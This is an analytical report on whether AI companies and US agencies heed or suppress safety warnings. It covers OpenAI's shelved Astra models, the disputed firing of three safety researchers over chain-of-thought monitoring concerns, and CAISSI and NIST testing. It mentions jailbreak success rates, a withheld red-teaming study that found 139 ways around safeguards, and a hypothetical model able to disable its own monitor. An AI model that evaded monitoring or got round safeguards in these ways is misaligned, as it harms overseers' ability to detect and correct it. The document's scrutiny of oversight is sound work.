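Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company should not make that decision. The same executives could decide differently next time, and nobody outside the company could overrule them. The public account of the tests also comes mainly from OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to look careful.

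Staff concerns may also have helped stop an erotic version of ChatGPT earlier in 2026. OpenAI halted the project indefinitely after employees and investors worried about risks to minors and unhealthy emotional dependence, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*, citing the Financial Times. Since investors objected too, it is unclear how much the employees influenced the decision.

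### What the heeded warnings had in common

The table leaves out Coxon, because he was asking for a change across the industry and no single company could grant it.

| Warning | Form | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | Written risk assessment | Google launched |
| Copilot Designer, 2023–24 | Internal reports, then public letters | Microsoft kept the product available and blocked some prompts |
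| Superalignment resources, 2024 | Internal disagreement, then a resignation | OpenAI broke up the team |
| Monitoring of tests, before July 2026 | Emails to executives | OpenAI continued the tests |
| Erotic chatbot, 2026 | Internal debate, with investors also worried | OpenAI halted the project |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Tests of hacking ability | OpenAI delayed the release and tightened security |
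| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Tests of behaviour | OpenAI shelved the release |

Both Astra warnings came from tests the company had ordered, and staff could compare the results with a standard for release. The company did not release a model that fell short until somebody had dealt with the problem. The employees who emailed about monitoring had no such standard to cite. They also lacked evidence, because without the monitoring they were asking for, the company would have few records of agents misbehaving in its tests.

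The people giving the warning also had different positions. Jain ran the department responsible for safety and could explain the decision to the press, whereas the two employees had to persuade executives worried about a release date. Access to the right person seems to matter for outsiders too. According to DT Next, when the security researcher Patrick Wardle reported a serious flaw in ChatGPT in September, his report stalled in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly.

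A formal assessment did not help the Bard reviewers, because their director could change it and Google did not treat their recommendation as binding.

Timing may explain the Astra decisions better than the form of the warnings does. OpenAI made both decisions within three months of the Hugging Face attack, while state attorneys general were asking questions and the public was watching. A year earlier, OpenAI might have gone ahead with a launch after the same test results. The erotic chatbot is a partial exception, because OpenAI halted it before the attack.

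Seven cases are too few to show which explanation is right. Companies heeded three of the seven warnings, including both of those that came after the attack. If timing made no difference, both later warnings would still be heeded by chance one time in seven. Two of the three formal assessments succeeded. If formality made no difference, at least two would still succeed by chance more than one time in three. The evidence is weaker than these odds suggest, because both patterns became apparent only after the outcomes were known, and the two Astra decisions came from the same company within eight weeks.

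Like other collections of public cases, the sample also tends to miss warnings that a company heeded quietly or that proved wrong, because few people hear of them. But a company has a reason to announce a launch it cancelled for safety, so the Astra decisions may make OpenAI look more receptive to warnings than it usually is.

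## Disputed dismissals of AI safety staff

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in the same week that it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's test results. OpenAI says the researchers mishandled sensitive information, and they say the company's reasons were a pretext. AI companies have had at least four similar disputes since 2020. To judge any of them, an outsider needs to know what the employee had said and to whom, how soon the dismissal followed, what reason the employer gave, how the employee answered it, and whether documents or an independent finding support either side.

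### What the three OpenAI researchers had said

Balesni and Korbak were among the researchers who worried that new designs would let models reason without writing down their steps in a record known as a chain of thought. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, the two led a paper arguing that developers should preserve the chain of thought so they could monitor models. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. By the summer of 2026, some staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that could let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning.

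Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a draft proposal asking companies not to adopt such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He told the Wall Street Journal, in the article republished by Hindustan Times, that he also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt.

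Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR hired Greenblatt to help with the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Wang coined the term "pacing", which the July petition for a slower pace adopted.

All three had also expressed alarm in public. thezvi reproduces a post in which Balesni, while at OpenAI, put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI had tolerated open criticism from these researchers, which is evidence against the idea that it dismisses anyone who complains, though executives may still have lost patience.

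### The leak investigation

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too was worried about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak.

OpenAI's security team questioned several employees and asked Balesni, Korbak and Wang to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the three had set their messages to disappear. A week later, the company called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers deny sharing any with anyone outside OpenAI.

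The researchers describe the reasons they heard as follows:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations and used disappearing messages | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way, through unapproved channels and with disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley |
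| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

The dismissed researchers say that OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that nobody told him what he had wrongly said or when he had said it, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

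An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself. OpenAI must therefore object to something else Wang did, but it has not said publicly what.

### The letter of 8 October and OpenAI's answer

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They wrote that they had followed "the working norms of the time" and had coordinated with board members and top executives about their outside contacts. They also denied being the source of The Information's story, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They urged the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers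 talk openly with outside experts under clear rules.

An OpenAI research leader had already told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. In a public statement on 9 October, OpenAI said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", Financial Express reported. The company said it forgives good-faith mistakes, has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and did not want to argue about the case in public. It told NPR that each of the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ.

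If OpenAI is right, the letter leaves out the worst of what the researchers did. Nobody outside the company can check this, because OpenAI has not described that conduct. thezvi, who is generally sympathetic to the researchers, accepts that OpenAI could have good legal, ethical and practical reasons for keeping quiet. Those reasons apply more to publishing an accusation than to explaining it to the people accused. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three researchers directly and predicted that it would not, because he believed the stated reason was a pretext. Silence from OpenAI would be weak evidence of that, since a company that expects a lawsuit or is still looking for a leaker may put nothing in writing even when its reason is genuine.

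### Developments since then

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded to the first news report on 1 October by saying it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

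The House members asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until there is independent oversight. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also complained that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention that employees had warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. That omission gives the members a reason to ask more precise questions, but unlike a subpoena, a letter from individual members doesn't oblige a company to answer.

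The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with outside auditors, but on 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three researchers consider the terms a retreat from the employee-like access that Altman had promised in September. Apollo Research, one of the assessors, may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. An employee who talks to Apollo under these terms should be safer from an accusation of leaking, but any warning they give is less likely to reach the public.

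California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November as well. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI has an internal culture of putting growth ahead of safety and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. A general allegation about culture cannot show why OpenAI dismissed three particular people. But if the state obtains internal records as the case proceeds, they may include what executives wrote about the staff who had warned them.

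### Devin Kim and xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 as an early member of its post-training team, which refines a model's behavior after pretraining. xAI dismissed him in September 2025, days before he was due to present his safety findings to the company's leaders. He sued on 9 June 2026, alleging that xAI had punished him for raising concerns about its chatbot, Grok. This timeline comes from *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a law firm's blog post about the lawsuit, which is a much weaker source than a court's findings would be.

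The timing could be strong evidence that the dismissal was related to the presentation. If an employee gives one such presentation a year, an unrelated dismissal would fall in the week before it only about one time in 50. But the timing would be weak evidence if Kim arranged the presentation after learning his job was at risk, or if the managers who dismissed him did not know about it. Calendar entries and messages from that month could settle both points.

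### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

Ryan Beiermeister, who led OpenAI's product policy team, opposed the company's plan for an "adult mode", an erotic version of ChatGPT that OpenAI later halted. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that she had told colleagues she feared it would harm users and doubted the company could keep adult content away from teenagers. OpenAI had dismissed her in early January, alleging sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

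The halting of the project makes her objections look reasonable, but it doesn't show why she lost her job. Even if she was right about the product, she could have mistreated a colleague or been falsely accused of it. OpenAI had a separate reason to keep its evidence confidential, because publishing it could expose the person who complained. An independent investigator would need to see the original complaint and know when it arrived and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints about executives who supported adult mode.

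### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Timnit Gebru

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, and the public did not at first know what the information was, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, which Jan Leike co-led.

In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with board members, and the company gave him a warning for doing so. He said it later dismissed him for sending three outside researchers a document about safety measures, from which he believed he had removed anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI told him it would only have warned him for this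 if he had not shared the security memo. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, the document gave OpenAI grounds for punishing him and the memo made the punishment more severe. The evidence for that key remark is his own recollection. OpenAI may also have had a motive that had little to do with safety or secrecy. When its board removed Altman in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding his return, but Aschenbrenner appears not to have signed it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

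Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru in 2020 is better documented. Gebru co-led the company's ethical AI team and had written a paper with colleagues and outside researchers on the risks of large language models. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She replied with conditions, including that Google explain who had objected and why, and said she would arrange a date to leave if it refused. She also complained to a staff mailing list that the company was silencing marginalised people. In early December Google told her that it was accepting her resignation immediately, and cited her message to the list as behaviour unfit for a manager.

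Gebru says that she did not resign and that Google fired her. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also calls it a firing. Google's head of AI research said she had submitted the paper too late for the company's two-week review. Colleagues replied that Google enforced this deadline unevenly. The company investigated her departure and announced changes to its procedures in 2021, but did not publish its findings.

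Even after the main messages became public, people disagreed about whether her offer to leave under certain conditions was a resignation. Her colleagues' answer about the deadline was more useful, because it raised the question of how Google had treated other researchers who submitted papers late, which records could settle.

### Why a real breach doesn't rule out retaliation

An employee who breaks a rule can still lose their job mainly because of their criticism. This is especially likely when the rule bans something so common that managers could find a violation by almost anyone. If Korbak is right that disappearing messages are normal in Silicon Valley, a company that bans them has grounds to discipline much of its staff and must choose whom to pursue.

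Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the safety team at Lena's company has discussed work with outside researchers on an unapproved app. Managers find out and dismiss 10% of the rule-breakers who have never criticised a launch and 60% of those who have. Every dismissed critic broke the rule, but if the critics' breaches were no worse than anyone else's, five out of six of them would have kept their jobs had they not criticised the company. The managers may not notice that they are treating critics more harshly. Someone who has annoyed an executive for months is less likely to get the benefit of the doubt about a suspicious message.

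On the other hand, critics may commit more serious breaches. A researcher who works with outside auditors has more chances to reveal confidential information by accident, and one who believes that a secret endangers the public may be more willing to reveal it deliberately. Dismissed employees also have reason to describe a serious breach as trivial. Courts have rules for deciding cases with mixed motives, but applying them requires evidence, and in these disputes the employer usually holds most of it.

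OpenAI itself has complained about an employer that mixes private and work communications. In counterclaims filed on 27 November, it said that Apple encourages employees to work on their personal devices and accounts, then continues to access these after they leave, to "monitor and ensnare departing employees" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*). The counterclaims answer a lawsuit in which Apple accuses OpenAI of stealing its secrets. OpenAI's own case is different because it asked for access to the researchers' phones while it still employed them. But in its complaint, OpenAI recognises that an employer can allow private and work communications to mix and later use this against an employee.

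The timing of the three OpenAI researchers' dismissals is weak evidence of the motive. They had raised concerns for months, so a dismissal on almost any date would have followed one of their warnings. OpenAI also dismissed them about a month after the leak it was investigating. The timing is consistent with retaliation, a genuine response to the leak, or both.

The disappearing messages are also ambiguous evidence, and to interpret them investigators need to know how many innocent employees use them. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that a particular employee is a leaker, and that 90% of leakers use disappearing messages. Finding them raises that chance to only about 14% if 60% of innocent employees also use them, but to 67% if 5% do. An innocent employee also can't use the deleted messages to show what was shared, and so loses the best evidence for the defence.

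### Evidence that could separate the motives

The most useful evidence would be what happened to other employees who did the same thing. OpenAI questioned more people than the three it dismissed, so it may already have this evidence. Suppose investigators found that 20 employees had used an unapproved app for work, and 5 of those were outspoken critics. If the company dismissed three of the 20 and all three were critics, that would be strong evidence of unequal treatment, provided the breaches were similar, because a random choice would produce this result less than 1% of the time. But if those three were the only ones who had discussed an unreleased model's design with an outsider, the comparison would be of little use.

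Records from before the decision could also help. A security report written before anyone knew whose phone was involved would support OpenAI, while a message from an executive asking for a reason to remove a critic would support the researchers. Balesni's written permission to speak to Greenblatt, if it exists, might show which subjects and channels it covered. It would also help to know whether the people who chose the punishment had disagreed with the researchers about model designs.

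Investigators could look for the source of the leak to The Information by comparing the details in its story with what each employee knew, but that might leave many suspects. Anyone at OpenAI who could access its code could see technical details of many projects, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. So if a safety researcher knew a secret, that would be weak evidence that they had leaked it.

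An independent investigator, such as a retired judge with technical advisers, could examine all this without publishing any model designs. The investigator would also need to hear from the researchers and report whether the company had treated similar breaches alike. OpenAI has said that it investigated thoroughly, but that does not replace an independent investigation, because the company is a party to the dispute.

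### Fear among staff and the need for secrecy

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. The researchers wrote in their letter that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. These are second-hand accounts from people in a dispute with the company. thezvi noted that OpenAI's current staff had not commented publicly on the case, which one would expect if they were frightened, but also if lawyers had told them not to discuss it. OpenAI could find out more by checking whether its safety staff have reported fewer problems or talked less to assessors since October.

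Dismissals can have a chilling effect whether or not they were justified. If OpenAI had said that it dismissed someone for sending an outsider a diagram of an unreleased model, other employees could avoid doing that and keep criticising. Since they know only that three colleagues broke "clear policies", a cautious employee has to avoid everything the three did, including the useful parts. The vague explanation that protects the company in a lawsuit may therefore do the most damage to its safety work. Aschenbrenner's case suggests that a precise reason can also hurt the company, because he could repeat it in public and invite people to judge it.

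OpenAI has secrets to protect. In October federal prosecutors accused one of its engineers, who has pleaded not guilty, of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Five people told The Indian Express that staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders about weak security since before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and that foreign governments could have obtained sensitive information fairly easily. In August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. Its stricter treatment of leaks in September may have been part of the same effort. People who fear dangerous AI, including Aschenbrenner, have often asked for better security themselves.

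But a company that tightens a rule should tell its staff before punishing them for what it used to accept. The researchers say their contacts with outsiders were normal at the time. If so, a warning would have protected OpenAI's secrets about as well as dismissal, at least for employees who meant no harm. A warning would not have been enough if OpenAI found that one of them had deliberately leaked a design.

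The secret design in this dispute was valuable to a competitor and could also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI could let staff tell approved assessors how much of a model's reasoning people can still read, without describing the design that causes the change. That would protect most of the design's commercial value while letting outsiders assess the risk, though a skilled competitor might still learn something from the result.

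Staff would still need a safe way to have these conversations. If Lena uses an app that her employer can read, she may not tell an assessor that her manager ignored her. If she uses one that deletes her messages, she can't prove later that she kept the company's secrets. An outside lawyer could keep an encrypted archive of conversations between staff and approved assessors, and open it only for an investigator examining a specific accusation. The company could then investigate leaks without searching personal phones, and Lena would have a record to defend herself with.

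## Cases from inside government

Government employees who test AI models have no company shares to lose, and reporting danger is part of their job. But political appointees can replace their director, stop their publications or move their office without punishing anyone for a particular warning. In 2026 the Trump administration replaced the director of CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, told the centre to stop publishing assessments and began moving its senior staff closer to the White House.

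### CAISSI's directors

The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. After President Trump returned to office in 2025, its staff were told to focus on reducing ideological bias in AI systems and on "America First" work, according to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*, which cites Wired.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that national security had long been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The small centre kept the job of testing models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’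 in AISI Rebrand*.

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, but he held the post for only four days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that, according to the department, it had decided to go in another direction and had selected Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, while Burns was still settling in. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, says that the White House abruptly asked Burns to resign. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models.

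Neither version suggests that Burns lost the post because of a warning, and he hardly had time to give one. His removal could still make later warnings less likely. Many of the people best able to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and they may now wonder whether they would lose a government job over the next quarrel with a former employer.

Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always intended the appointment to be temporary. The April statement that Mitchell quotes called him the "next Director" and mentioned no time limit, but announcements often omit time limits. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the department gave no further details. Arvind Raman, who runs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the centre,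 became acting director. The centre still had no permanent head in November.

### The end of published assessments

The centre used to publish detailed results. In autumn 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. When testers used a common technique for getting round a model's safeguards, known as jailbreaking, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Figures like these could help a business choose a model.

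On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let the centre test new models before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that the announcement had disappeared from the department's website by 11 May. The Journal's sources said White House officials had ordered its removal while they finished an executive order on AI testing. Trump signed the order on 2 June. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order.

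If the Journal's anonymous sources are right, this instruction shows that the government withheld AI findings, but not that anyone wanted to bury a particular result. The centre kept testing models and working with other agencies, so officials could still read its warnings when the public could not. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to leave out technical details, but it hardly requires withholding the conclusion.

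The centre still published some work. In July it and Britain's AI Security Institute released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited the assessment in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August. He asked why the administration had changed the directors, removed the page about testing agreements and blocked the reports. He also complained that the centre no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump's AI Action Plan called for such research.

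Khanna wrote in a letter that, according to public reporting, the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall. This claim goes further than the department's account of Fall's exit, and the letter contains no new evidence for it.

Ten days earlier, five Democratic senators had criticised the government's "black-box" process for restricting access to advanced models. At the time, the administration had not said publicly what its new testing framework contained or who had seen it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Democrats were in the minority in both houses, so they could not force anyone to answer. They won both houses in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and from January they can issue subpoenas.

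### Closer to the White House

By October the centre had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff from repercussions.

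Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect, because there may be no record of who asked for a change. The Associated Press presents this as a concern and does not describe any altered findings.

Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It lacked influence before. In June the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre seems to have tested the technology days before Anthropic took it offline, but its results apparently had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. On funding, Kratsios told a House committee in July that the centre "can certainly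 benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

Both readings could be right, since an adviser who brings a test result to the president can also soften it first. A larger budget would support the hopeful reading, and so would a return to publishing, particularly if some results embarrassed the administration or an American company it favoured.

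The British institute is the natural comparison. The table combines figures from the Associated Press and Transformer.

| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with a government loan | Roughly $80–90 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than three times the American number |
| Direct power to regulate companies | No | No |
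| Vulnerabilities credited to it in company reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | None | Several |
| Link to the head of government | Informal reporting to a White House office | Its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser |

The sources give the British budget only as a multiple of the American one. The Associated Press puts it at eight times $10 million, and Transformer at almost six times the larger figure that includes the loan, so the two estimates are roughly equal.

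The British institute is also close to its head of government, which suggests that testers can be close to a leader and still be useful. It has more staff to find faults, and companies publish some of what it finds. If only the president saw CAISSI's results, outsiders couldn't tell when he ignored a finding.

Congress has given CAISI $10 million in each of the past three years. A House bill would raise this to $20 million and write the centre into law, which would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year.

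### The red-teaming report NIST never published

An earlier case began in October 2024, before Trump took office, when NIST worked with the non-profit Humane Intelligence on a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe the exercise in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. The organisers held an online contest with 457 entrants and chose the red team from the 30 best performers. At a security conference in Virginia, two teams then tried to make products from four AI developers misbehave in six categories of risk. They also judged whether NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI was useful for this kind of testing.

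The participants found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, a summary of Wired's reporting. For example, Meta's Llama model gave information about joining terrorist groups when prompted in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Participants also found some categories in NIST's guide too vague to apply.

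NIST never published the report. A participant confirms this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), noting that it was January 2025 at the time and leaving readers to infer the reason. Several people familiar with the matter told Wired that officials withheld the report to avoid a clash with the incoming administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

If those people are right, officials withheld the findings because they expected an objection, and may not have needed an order to do so. Their fear had some basis. In a July 2025 plan, the new administration told NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" and "diversity, equity, and inclusion" from its risk framework, and one participant suspected that the report was withheld because of hostility to such subjects. Yet the same plan called for this kind of red teaming, so a version with different wording might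 have been welcome.

The change of government probably does not fully explain the decision, because a former NIST employee told Wired that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under Biden too. NIST may also have been reluctant because the report criticised its guide. Outsiders can say that NIST withheld a finished study and that insiders blamed politics, but they cannot tell who made the decision without seeing the internal messages.

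The secrecy harmed the four developers less than it harmed everyone else. Their representatives attended the exercise, so the developers had a chance to learn about the flaws and fix them. Other businesses that had built products on Llama did not get the same warning from NIST. Kennedy and colleagues published an account a year later, but they described the design of the exercise, not the 139 methods, and called the government partner "undisclosed".

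### Weapons testers with less time

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is an independent office that checks whether new weapons work before troops depend on them. Congress put it in charge of live-fire testing in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about an armoured vehicle. The office also examines military AI. In t3n's *Auf die Hälfte reduziert*, Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who is now an engineering professor, calls the office the last hurdle before a technology goes into use.

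In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. It had 45 posts by September. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). On those figures, the number of programmes per post rose from about two to nearly four. Staff told the auditors that they now had to assess weapons outside their fields.

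GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. It did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office had missed. Some programmes had left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed testing. Mark Cancian, a defence expert who used to work with the office, said the cuts made him nervous, but he did not expect them to make an effective system ineffective. The audit is therefore evidence of a structural risk, but it doesn't show that Hegseth or anyone else suppressed a tester's warning.

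The public has also lost access to the office's work. On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports to a network that requires a military identity card. It said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). That danger is plausible, because AI is good at this kind of work. But Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires the office to publish the reports online. Officials also briefly took the reports offline after the September 2001 attacks, but still gave printed copies to news organisations.

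A second GAO audit, published in October 2026, looked at how the Pentagon makes sure people build and use its AI responsibly. The department had 378 uses of AI in February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The auditors surveyed officials from ten projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their projects' requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

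Pentagon teams are supposed to look for AI risks, but it was less clear where they could report them. The office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts, and its working council, where different parts of the department discuss problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that officials from four parts of the department told GAO they had run into difficulties during that time that more collaboration could have helped with. The council's organisers said they had been busy with other work, such as guidance on generative AI. An engineer with a concern could have kept quiet for most of a year because there was no meeting to raise it at.

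### What analysts learn from a dismissal

Intelligence analysts have a more direct reason for caution. In the spring of 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, examined the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. Trump had justified fast deportations of Venezuelans by saying their government was directing the gang. The council found no such coordination.

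Weeks later Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, fired the council's acting head, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, according to Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump’s Venezuela-gang claims* (2025). Each had more than 25 years of experience in intelligence. Gabbard's office said it fired them for opposing Trump but gave no examples, according to an Associated Press report in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The office described the firings as part of an effort to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. Gabbard also moved the council from the CIA to her own offices, according to The Hill's *Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials*.

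The timing and the lack of examples make retaliation plausible. CNN noted that the dismissals came shortly after the declassified assessment had undercut one of the administration's central legal arguments. Gabbard may have thought the two were biased, but without examples nobody can compare their conduct with that of officials who kept their jobs.

Whatever the real reason for the dismissals, they could make other analysts more cautious, because those analysts know that two senior people lost their jobs soon after contradicting the president in writing. An analyst with an unwelcome finding about AI might delay it, describe it as less certain than it is, or leave out the sentence that a newspaper would quote.

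The effect would reach officials who never asked for it. In the earlier example, analysts flagged 90% of flawed projects and 10% of sound ones, so a project without a flag had only about a 0.1% chance of being flawed. If frightened analysts withheld half their warnings, that chance would rise about fivefold, to 0.6%, but an official who heard no warning would feel as safe as before.

The case shows how punishment for one assessment could silence others, but not how often this has happened with AI. The dispute was about a gang, not AI, and the published accounts of CAISI do not describe a tester losing a job over a finding.

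### Obstacles a company tester does not face

Suppose Lena leaves her company for CAISI and finds that another company's unreleased model can disable its own monitor. She has access to the model only because its developer agreed to lend it. No law requires the developer or any federal agency to act on what she finds. If her report delayed a launch, the developer might offer less access next time and point to the private assessors it already pays or invites in. Her managers would therefore have a reason to word the report gently even if nobody in politics cared about it.

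The report would next need approval from her superiors. If four officials have to approve it, and each independently lets 90% of such reports through unchanged, about 66% of reports would survive intact. With two more officials at the White House, the figure would be about 53%, although none of the six is especially hostile. Outsiders could not tell which reports had changed unless they saw the drafts. A list of each edit and who made it would solve much of this problem.

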